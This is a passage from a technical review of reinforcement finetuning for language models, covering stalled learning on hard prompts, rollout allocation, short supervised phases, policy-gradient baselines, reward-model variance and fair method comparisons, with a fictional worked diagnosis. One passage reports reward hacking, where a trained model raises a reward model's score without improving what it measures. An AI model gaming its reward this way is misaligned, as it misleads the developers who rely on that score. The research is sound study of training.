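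Newer models behave similarly on hard problems. Qu and colleagues tried an entropy bonus, which made entropy grow out of control. They also tried raising PPO's upper clipping limit so that rare correct rollouts could gain more probability in one update, but entropy rose again and the model solved no more problems than with the bonus. When they trained directly for pass@k, the results got worse as k increased.

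The effect of an entropy bonus can also depend on prompt difficulty. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) combined the bonus with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This gave the best reward on problems the model solved 30% to 60% of the time, but it destabilised training on problems the model solved at most once in 16 attempts. The average reward on a mixed dataset could hide both effects.

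### A short phase of supervised finetuning

Running SFT before RFT raised the NarrativeQA reward to 0.537, more than five times the default result. SFT alone reached 0.493, and RFT then added 0.044, whereas it had added nothing without SFT.

Razin and colleagues reasoned that if SFT helps by removing vanishing gradients, a short SFT phase should be enough, because RFT can take over once the rewards vary. They cut SFT to 40% of the usual steps and 1% of the labelled inputs. RFT then reached a reward of about 0.52, which is 96% of what it reached after a full SFT phase and more than full SFT achieved alone. The short phase also greatly reduced the number of inputs with a small reward standard deviation.

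The vanishing-gradient account predicts these results, but they do not prove it, because SFT also makes good answers easier to sample. The short SFT phase had labels for only 1% of the inputs, so it probably taught the model something general, such as to answer the question instead of continuing the text. A model that has learned this produces good answers more often on the unlabelled inputs too.

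An experiment could separate the effect of better sampling from that of a larger expected gradient by giving the original model enough extra rollouts to make up for its lower success rate. In the Canberra example, the original model would need about 420 rollouts per group to find a success as often as the SFT model does with four. If it then learned about as fast as the SFT model, sampling would have been the main obstacle. If it still hardly improved, the small expected gradient would be the better explanation. The experiment needs a method such as RLOO, because larger groups change how GRPO weights hard prompts.

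Qu and colleagues raised the success rate without training on correct answers. They added the beginning of a human-written solution to some of the hard prompts and rewarded the model for completing it. The model learned to solve about 10% more of the hard problems, and the improvement carried over to prompts without the hint. Ordinary RFT can therefore make progress on these problems once successes are common enough. But hints, like SFT, do not show whether the gain comes from better sampling or from a larger expected gradient.

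### Training on the hard prompts alone

Removing the easy problems tests whether they hinder learning on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues trained a model on 256 hard problems, with and without 256 easier ones. With the easier problems included, the model improved faster on the hard ones at first but levelled off lower than when it trained on the hard problems alone. In a smaller experiment with one hard and one easy problem, adding the easy problem greatly increased the number of steps needed to solve the hard one, even when the two were closely related. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, the tendency of training to keep improving the model on problems where it already earns rewards.

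Prakash and Buvanesh saw the opposite on their graph task, where the model never solved the hard graphs until they added suitable easier ones. Qu and colleagues' model could eventually solve about 6% of its hard problems without help. If removing the easy prompts restarts progress, competition between prompts was probably part of the problem. If the model still never succeeds, competition may have contributed, but removing it was not enough.

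### More rollouts per prompt

Razin and colleagues thought more accurate gradient estimates were "unlikely to be useful" for inputs with a small reward standard deviation, because the expected gradient itself is near zero. But later researchers have improved results on hard prompts by drawing more rollouts.

Li and colleagues calculated that a prompt with a success rate of 0.01 needs about 230 rollouts for a 90% chance of producing both a success and a failure. Giving every prompt that many would take a lot of compute, so their method, Knapsack RL, keeps the total number of rollouts fixed and divides them unequally among prompts.

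The method estimates each prompt's success rate p from the previous pass through the data. It then values a possible number of rollouts, N, as:

(1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N) · p(1 − p)²

The first factor is the chance of seeing both outcomes. The second approximates how much an update would raise the success rate, and is largest at p = 1/3. An algorithm for the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit a fixed capacity) finds the best division. Prompts with no observed successes share what is left.

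Prompts received eight rollouts on average, and some received up to 93. Across four models, the average benchmark score was 1.9 to 3.8 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. Li and colleagues estimate that ordinary GRPO would need about twice the compute to match these scores.

The gains on the hardest prompts were smaller. After 1,000 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still failed every attempt on 3,596 of the 17,917 training prompts, compared with 3,793 under ordinary GRPO. It had solved 577 of these 3,596 prompts at least once during training.

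Knapsack RL changes both how many rollouts each prompt gets and how much each prompt influences the update, so it is not a pure test of sampling. In Li and colleagues' gradient formula, each prompt contributes a sum over its rollouts, which gives a prompt with 93 rollouts more influence than a prompt with eight.

The BroRL experiment by Liu and colleagues has a similar problem. When they increased rollouts per prompt from 16 to 512, they also cut the number of prompts per step from 512 to 128. Each step therefore used eight times as many rollouts, and they raised the learning rate by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The improvement cannot be credited to the increase in rollouts per prompt alone.

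In this comparison, drawing the same number of rollouts in small groups was less effective. After roughly 11 million additional rollouts, the mathematics score rose from 61.69 to 62.62 with groups of 512, but only to 62.02 with groups of 16. These differences are small, and on some benchmarks neither version improved consistently. Liu and colleagues suggest that 512 rollouts may still be too few for some of the harder problems.

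Cheng and colleagues varied the number of rollouts more systematically, using about 120,000 GPU-hours. The best number per prompt increased with the compute budget and then levelled off. On easier problems, 2,048 rollouts did no better than 512, and on hard problems the best number levelled off sooner. Extra rollouts made the model more reliable on easy problems and helped it find rare successes on hard ones.

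They also found that the learning rate has to change with the total number of rollouts per step. For large batches, scaling it with the square root of the batch size worked better than keeping it fixed or scaling it linearly. An experimenter who changes only the number of rollouts may therefore be comparing a well-tuned run with a badly tuned one. Trying a few learning rates for each group size avoids this.

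### How rare the successes were

Differences in success rate explain most of the disagreement about rollouts. At a success rate of 0.01, a group of 512 contains about five successes on average. The expected gradient on the correct answer in a simple softmax is 0.0099, about 4% of its maximum of 0.25, which is small but usable, so estimating it more accurately can help. At a success rate of 0.0001, five successes take about 50,000 rollouts on average, and the expected gradient is still about 100 times smaller than at 0.01.

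The BroRL results suggest that much of the benefit came from moderately rare outcomes. The training method discards groups in which every rollout is right or every rollout is wrong. It kept 41% of the rollouts with groups of 16 and 62% with groups of 512. A prompt with a success rate of 0.01 passes this filter 15% of the time with 16 rollouts and 99% of the time with 512. At a success rate of 0.0001, it passes only 5% of the time even with 512, so prompts with such low success rates could have contributed little to the increase in rollouts kept. Some of that increase may also have come from prompts that the model nearly always solved.

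Razin and colleagues' prediction applies to prompts where success is much rarer, such as the difficult inputs in their classification experiments. It may not apply to every stalled NarrativeQA input, because ten outputs per input are too few to distinguish a success rate of 0.01 from one of 0.0001. More rollouts might have helped on some of those inputs, but Razin and colleagues did not test this.

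### More signal without a higher plateau

Having more groups with differing rewards does not always improve results. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to read a conversation and decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all eight rollouts earned the same reward, which gave GRPO no learning signal.

To increase the learning signal, Mendi and Bent raised the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0, doubled the group size to 16 and extended training from 150 to 250 steps. The share of groups with identical rewards fell to about 3 in 16, and they estimate that the usable gradient grew five- to tenfold. Performance on held-out conversations still levelled off in the same range as before.

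The run changed three settings at once, so an improvement would have been hard to attribute to any one of them. This matters less because nothing improved, unless one change, perhaps the higher temperature, cancelled the benefit of another. The result therefore suggests that a general shortage of informative groups was not the main obstacle. However, the extra signal may have come mostly from prompts on which the model was unsure, while prompts it confidently got wrong still produced only failures.

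The measurement also limits the conclusion, because a test with only 60 held-out examples could easily have missed a gain of a few points. The test also used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent, while the training reward counted correct decisions, so training might have raised the reward without raising macro-F1.

In another run, Mendi and Bent penalised the model for staying silent when it should have spoken. After training, the model missed 16% of the moments to speak, down from 58%, although it also spoke far too often. The training system could therefore change the model's behaviour, which makes a general software fault less likely.

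In *Where RLOO Stops on Countdown*, a Stanford course project, Gupta trained a model with 500 million parameters to reach a target number by combining three or four given numbers. The share of groups with identical rewards stayed near 28% throughout training, but nearly all of these groups contained only wrong answers at the start, and most contained only correct ones by the end.

Gupta then tried six changes, including starting with easier problems, adding randomness and allowing longer answers. None raised single-attempt accuracy above the original 56%. Eleven of the 50 test problems remained unsolved after 320 attempts each across five versions of the model, and all eleven needed multiplication or division. Gupta concludes that the model had reached a limit of its abilities. But a model with a success rate of nearly 1% on a problem could also fail 320 times, so these failures do not show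 that the model cannot represent the solutions.

### A worked diagnosis

In a fictional example, a developer trains a model with 4 billion parameters on 1,000 mathematics problems, using RLOO with 128 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. The average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.70 in 500 steps and stays there for another 500. The log shows that the model now solves 700 of the problems almost every time and fails every recent attempt at the other 300.

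The grader is the easiest thing to check. The developer submits a known correct solution for each of the 300 prompts, written in the model's usual format. The grader rejects six because their reference answers contain typos. Only 2% of the failed rollouts reached the length limit. Grading errors and truncation therefore cannot explain the failures on the other 294 prompts.

To check for a general software fault, the developer next trains a fresh copy of the starting model on 200 problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Training accuracy reaches 97%, so the algorithm, settings and software work when successes are common.

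The developer then samples 1,024 rollouts from the stalled checkpoint for each of the 294 prompts. This uses as many rollouts as 147 training steps. The model solves 114 of the prompts at least once, with an average of ten successes each, and never solves the other 180.

Some of those 180 prompts may have had no successes by chance, so the developer draws another 1,024 rollouts for each. The developer needs a new sample because the first one was used to select these prompts. The model fails all 184,320 new attempts, so its average success rate on these prompts is probably below 3/184,320, or about 0.0016%.

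On the 114 prompts with some successes, the average success rate is about 1%. The developer compares two ways of allocating the same number of rollouts to these prompts, both with 32 prompts per step. They run each version with two learning rates and two random seeds, and the table shows the average for each version's better learning rate.

| Rollouts per prompt | Steps | Chance of a success in a group at the start | Final success rate |
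|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,600 | 15% | 3% |
| 128 | 200 | 72% | 35% |

RLOO's expected gradient does not depend on group size, so the larger groups helped by making its estimates less noisy. If the expected gradient had been too small to use, both versions should have stayed nearly flat. The main obstacle on these 114 prompts was too few rollouts per step.

The same remedy is unlikely to work on the other 180 prompts because, at a success rate of 0.0016%, a group of 128 rollouts would contain a success only about 0.2% of the time. The developer instead runs a short phase of SFT on worked solutions to 90 of these prompts. On the 90 without worked solutions, the average success rate rises to 4%. RFT with 128 rollouts then raises the success rate above 50% on 60 of those 90, which shows that the model can represent their solutions.

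SFT has improved both the samples and the expected gradient, so the developer needs one more test to separate the two effects. The developer runs two versions of RFT from the stalled checkpoint, both with the 90 worked solutions added to the ordinary batches. The first version gives the solutions their full SFT weight. The second multiplies their gradient by 0.000016, the highest average success rate that is plausible given the samples. This is about the weight that maximising expected reward would give them, because the gradient of a success rate p is p times the gradient of log p.

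Both versions have the correct solutions, so neither has to find them by sampling. The model learns to solve the 90 prompts with the full weight, but their success rate does not measurably change in 500 steps with the reduced weight. Even perfect sampling would therefore probably not have raised the success rate on these prompts, because the expected gradient was too small. The test is approximate, since the worked solutions may differ from the ones the model would have found itself.

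RFT did not bring the remaining 30 prompts above 50%. If the model still never solves some of them, the developer cannot yet tell whether the 90 worked solutions taught the wrong skills or the model is too small. Training on solutions to closely related problems would test the first possibility, and giving a larger model the same training would test the second.

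## Making a fair comparison of training methods

A higher score does not always mean that a training method is better. The method may have used more rollouts, received more informative rewards or been tuned more. Two methods with equal scores can also differ greatly.

### Averages that hide a difference

This example uses a dataset with three kinds of prompt and two methods that start from the same model. The table gives the success rates before and after training.

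| Share of prompts | Before training | After method A | After method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both methods raised the average from 0.39 to 0.60, but only method B improved the model's results on the hardest prompts. Method A did better on the prompts that the model already solved half the time.

The tie depends on the mix of prompts. B is ahead by 0.1 on the hardest prompts and behind by 0.1 on the middle ones, so it wins overall if a dataset has more of the hardest prompts than middle ones and loses if it has fewer. Two teams could therefore test the same methods on different datasets and correctly report opposite winners.

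Researchers should report results separately for each range of starting success rates. Before training, they should sort the prompts into these ranges using the checkpoint that both methods start from, then measure that checkpoint's success rate on each group again with fresh rollouts. Some prompts that the model can occasionally solve will land in the "zero" group by chance, and without the second measurement, a method that learned nothing could appear to have learned to solve them.

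An average can mislead even within one group of prompts. Method B's average success rate of 0.1 on the hardest prompts could mean that the model solves each prompt in 10% of attempts, or that it always solves 10% of the prompts and never solves the rest. Only in the first case would further training often sample both successes and failures for the same prompt.

### How sampling can reverse a ranking

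In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved that methods that learn faster from exact gradients can be less reliable with sampled ones. They compared ordinary policy gradient with natural policy gradient and with normalised policy gradient, which rescales every gradient to length 1.

| Method | With exact gradients | With sampled gradients |
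|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | Shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps | Approaches the best action |
| Natural policy gradient | Shortfall shrinks exponentially | Can settle permanently on a worse action |
| Normalised policy gradient | Shortfall shrinks exponentially | Can settle permanently on a worse action |

A bandit, a task in which the learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions, shows how this happens. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) analyses a bandit with two actions, which earn 1 and 0. The learner subtracts a baseline of −1 from every reward, so it treats the actions as earning 2 and 1.

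Let p be the probability of the better action, and θ its logit minus the other action's logit. The exact natural gradient with respect to θ is always 1, so with a learning rate of 0.5, θ rises by 0.5 per step and p goes from 0.5 to 0.993 in ten steps. The ordinary gradient is p(1 − p), which raises p only to 0.76 in the same number of steps. An exact-gradient test would clearly favour natural policy gradient.

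Now let the learner sample one action per step. Under natural policy gradient, θ changes by:

- +0.5 × 2/p if the learner draws the better action
- −0.5 × 1/(1 − p) if it draws the worse one

The average change is still +0.5, but drawing the worse action makes that action more likely, because its reward is above the baseline. The table shows a run that draws the worse action every time.

| Draw | Probability of the better action before the draw | Chance that every draw so far was the worse action |
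|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.16 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.056 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.0045 | 24% |

The probability of the better action falls so fast that about 24% of runs never sample it. A learning rate of 0.2 reduces that share to about 4%. Chung and colleagues ran the bandit 100 times at each of three learning rates. Runs got stuck on the worse action 5%, 14% and 22% of the time, with the most failures at the highest rate.

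Ordinary policy gradient reacts less strongly. Drawing the worse action lowers θ by only 0.5 × p, which shrinks as p falls. After n such draws, p is roughly 2/n, which is large enough that the learner eventually draws the better action, though this can take a very long time. Chung and colleagues found that ordinary policy gradient with a negative baseline could also stay near the worse action for a whole experiment.

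Mei and colleagues measure this difference with the committal rate, which is how quickly an action's probability would approach 1 if the learner drew only that action. To be certain of reaching the best action, a method that keeps drawing a worse one must not let the total probability of the other actions shrink faster than about 1/t. In a broad class of methods, a method can either be certain to reach the best action, at a rate no better than 1/t, or converge faster and sometimes fail to reach it. Averaging over a fixed number of samples per step does not remove this trade-off.

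This trade-off may also help explain why results in reinforcement learning depend so much on the random seed. If a quarter of a method's runs fail, an experiment with four seeds will show no failures 32% of the time. Reporting only the best of the four would hide the failures more than 99% of the time.

### Baselines change what the learner tries next

Baselines are meant to reduce noise, but Chung and colleagues showed that the baseline that reduces it the most can be the wrong choice. They used natural policy gradient on a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and starting probabilities of about 0.006, 0.12 and 0.88.

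Chung and colleagues calculated the minimum-variance baseline at each step, then added 0.5 to it in some runs and subtracted 0.5 in others, which gives the same variance in both cases. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, but some with the lower one settled on the second-best. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also moved towards the second-best action, and Chung and colleagues proved that this baseline can trap the learner there permanently.

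The sign of each action's advantage explains the result. With a baseline of 0.5, the second-best action has an advantage of +0.2, so drawing it makes the learner more likely to draw it again. With a baseline of 0.85, its advantage is −0.15 and the best action's is +0.15, so every draw moves the policy towards the best action. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 has this effect, even if its variance is higher. The baseline therefore affects exploration, because each update changes which actions the learner is likely to try next.

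Chung and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 10 × 10 gridworld with four rooms and goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. They computed the value of each action exactly, so estimation error could not explain the differences. Low baselines made the policy settle early, and with the lowest baseline it reached no goal. High baselines kept the actions more varied and led to higher reward, although the policy did not fully settle on the best route.

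In the three-action bandit, using the policy's current expected reward as the baseline also led every run to the best action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that this baseline lets sampled natural policy gradient converge to the best policy at a rate of 1/t. The variance is unbounded with or without the baseline, so the benefit comes from less aggressive updates. RLOO and GRPO estimate this expected reward from a group of rollouts, so when every rollout in a group fails, they don't reinforce the failed answers as a negative baseline would.

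Garg and colleagues compared two estimators whose differences would not show up in an exact-gradient test. The usual estimator changes the logits of all the actions after each draw, while the alternative changes only the logit of the action drawn. If the baseline is the true expected reward, both estimators have the same average, so their exact-gradient versions are identical.

Garg and colleagues started a three-action policy with more than 99.9% of its probability on an action with zero reward, and added random noise to the rewards. After 1,000 steps, the policies trained with the exact gradient and the usual estimator had learned nothing, while the policy trained with the alternative estimator had learned to choose the best action. The noise had moved that policy's logits at random until it began to sample other actions. When they removed the noise, the policy trained with the alternative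 estimator failed too.

### What exact-gradient tests can still settle

These results are the main objection to relying on exact-gradient environments alone. Without sampling noise, one unlucky draw no longer makes the next more likely, so these environments can favour a method that would often fail in an ordinary run.

However, an exact-gradient test can rule out noisy estimates as the cause of a stall, even if sampling would change how the method ranks. This objection also applies less to the comparison between RFT and SFT in the classification experiments. SFT does not sample labels, so sampling would add noise only to RFT, which had already stalled without it. Noise might occasionally free a stuck policy, as it did with Garg and colleagues' alternative estimator, but it did not help the usual estimator.

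To rank methods, researchers can run each one twice in the same small environment, once with exact gradients and once with sampled ones. Both versions should start from the same checkpoint and use several seeds. If method A beats method B with exact gradients but loses to it with sampled ones, A's weakness is in how it handles sampling. Repeating the sampled version with larger groups shows whether more samples reduce that weakness. If A loses in both versions, better sampling is unlikely to help.

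It is unclear how often such reversals happen in language models. Mei and colleagues mainly analysed a single decision with noise-free rewards. Razin and colleagues point out that full natural policy gradient is also impractical for a large model, because it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. PPO draws on natural policy gradient but limits its updates by clipping, and RFT usually uses small learning rates. Clipping and small learning rates should both reduce the chance that a few unlucky rollouts trap the model, but neither guarantees that the ranking from an exact-gradient test will hold.

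### An accurate reward model can make training slower

The reward can be a confound too. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs it ranks in the right order. But accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, and the expected gradient depends on those differences.

In the Canberra example, the model answers Canberra with probability 0.1, Melbourne with 0.2 and Sydney with 0.7. Assume the true ranking is Canberra, then Melbourne, then Sydney. A reward model that scores them 1, 0.99 and 0.98 is perfectly accurate, but the expected gradient on Canberra is only 0.0016. Another reward model scores them 1, 0 and 0.1, which ranks one of the three pairs wrongly, but the expected gradient on Canberra is 0.083, about fifty times larger.

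Rescaling the first model's scores would fix this example, but it would not help a reward model that gives clearly different scores to unlikely outputs and nearly the same score to all the likely ones. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model of this kind can make training arbitrarily slow, while an almost entirely inaccurate reward model can make it fast.

They tested this on the 2.8-billion-parameter model described earlier, using a strong existing reward model as the ground truth in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own outputs and outputs from an existing dataset. They put all the rewards on the same scale, because doubling every reward quadruples the variance without separating the outputs any better. The table shows three of the five trained models, the ground truth, and the version of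 the ground truth with compressed differences.

| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own outputs | Accuracy on dataset outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the model's own outputs | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on dataset outputs | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

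In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model improved the ground-truth reward faster than training on the ground truth itself. After one epoch, the improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on outputs from the model being finetuned. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, and the negative one partly reflects the choice to include an accurate reward model with deliberately compressed rewards.

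The ranking of reward models can change with longer training, so the best one after one epoch may not be the best after ten. Razin and colleagues found that when training continued with a less accurate reward model, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. This is reward hacking, in which the language model learns to raise the reward model's score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

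The best reward model also depends on the language model, as Razin and colleagues found when they tested four public reward models on several versions of Pythia and Llama 3.2. The reward model with the lowest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, had the highest reward variance for every language model. Training with it produced the largest increase in its own reward, but this did not carry over to the ground-truth reward because the reward model was inaccurate.

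Researchers comparing RFT algorithms should use the same reward model for all of them and judge the results with a separate measure. If they are comparing reward models instead, they should test each one with several starting models and report how much its rewards vary across each model's outputs. Accuracy alone would not show that a reward model gives usefully different rewards to one language model's outputs but almost identical rewards to another's.

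### Comparing a policy with its own best attempts

Two methods with equal scores may differ in what they found during training. In *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Berseth (2025) proposes to measure this by comparing the policy's average return (the total reward from one attempt) with the return of the best experience it generated. A large gap suggests that the policy found good behaviour but did not learn to repeat it, and a small gap at a low score suggests that it never found any.

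In a deterministic environment, the best experience can be the single best attempt, because replaying the same actions gives the same result. For other environments, Berseth averages the top 5% of attempts, either from the whole run or from recent experience. To combine tasks, Berseth divides the gap by the improvement that was available:

(best experience − current policy) / (best experience − initial policy)

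A value of 0 means the policy matches its best experience, and 1 means it is no better than when it started.

Berseth tested PPO and DQN, which learns the value of each action, on video games and simulated robots, using four seeds. On five Atari games, the gap was about 0.68, so the policies had achieved about a third of the available improvement. DQN had the higher average score, but PPO was closer to the best of its recent experience. Berseth concludes that better exploration would help PPO more than DQN. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations raised the scores of both methods but also widened the gap.

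A gap between a policy's average return and its best experience can remain even when there is nothing left to learn. For example, if a policy's returns are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the top 5% average about 141. Some of DQN's gap also came from the random actions it takes to explore. On a simplified version of Breakout, removing those actions brought the policy close to its best experience.

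Berseth also argues that if two methods have equal scores, the one with the smaller gap is better, because it would score higher if both had the same experience. The gap alone does not establish this prediction. Training both methods on the same stored attempts would test it, although this might disadvantage methods designed to learn from their own fresh attempts.

The idea could help with language models, where the best rollout for a prompt is easy to store and grade again. If a method solved a prompt several times during training but rarely solves it afterwards, a complete lack of successes can't explain the failure. Each method needs the same number of rollouts for this comparison, because extra rollouts make a rare success more likely.

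However, the gap cannot detect a vanishing gradient on a prompt that the model almost never solves. At a success rate of one in a million, the best and average rollouts usually both earn zero, so the gap is zero and the problem looks like poor exploration. The exact gradient would also be almost zero. Berseth's estimator is therefore most useful on prompts with at least a few observed successes.

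### What to report

A comparison should include enough detail for readers to rule out the main confounds.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Starting success rates, with the number of rollouts used to measure them | In the graph-search experiments, all four methods learned the easier task and all four failed on the hardest, so neither result would predict the other |
| Rollouts per prompt, prompts per step and total rollouts | More rollouts reduce noise for REINFORCE, but for MaxRL they also change the objective |
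| Number formats for training, generating rollouts and testing | Methods that differed greatly in BF16 performed almost equally in FP16 |
| Information given to each method | On NarrativeQA, SFT learned from reference answers that RFT never received |
| Tuning effort for each method | More attempts give a method more chances of a lucky result |
| Number of seeds, with the result of every run | An average or a best run can hide occasional failures |

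Two methods can run for the same number of training steps but use different amounts of computation. Qi and colleagues estimate that existing corrections for the mismatch between the training software and the faster software that generates outputs add about 25% to the computation needed for training, because they require an extra pass through the model. They also note that training optimises the probabilities computed by the training software, while users receive outputs from the faster software. The best settings for one may not be the best for the other, so testing should use the software that will serve the model.

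Unequal tuning can produce a difference as large as many published improvements. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points. If a researcher tries three settings for one and thirty for the other, and the settings make no real difference, the best scores will be about 1.7 and 4.1 points above average. The second method would appear 2.4 points better by luck alone. Giving both methods the same tuning budget removes this advantage, and rerunning the chosen settings with new seeds removes the inflation from both scores.

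Three new seeds per method may still be too few. With the same two-point standard deviation, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so an observed advantage of two points would be weak evidence.

Small software changes can also affect how much results vary. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) describes a test on 160 generated control problems whose best possible results are known in advance. The researchers trained PPO with Adam on half of the problems and with RAdam, a variant of Adam, on the other half. The variance of the shortfall from the best possible result differed between the halves by a factor of about 2.6, far more than chance would be likely to produce if the shortfalls were normally distributed. Running both optimisers on all 160 problems would have been a cleaner test,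 because it would have compared them on the same problems.
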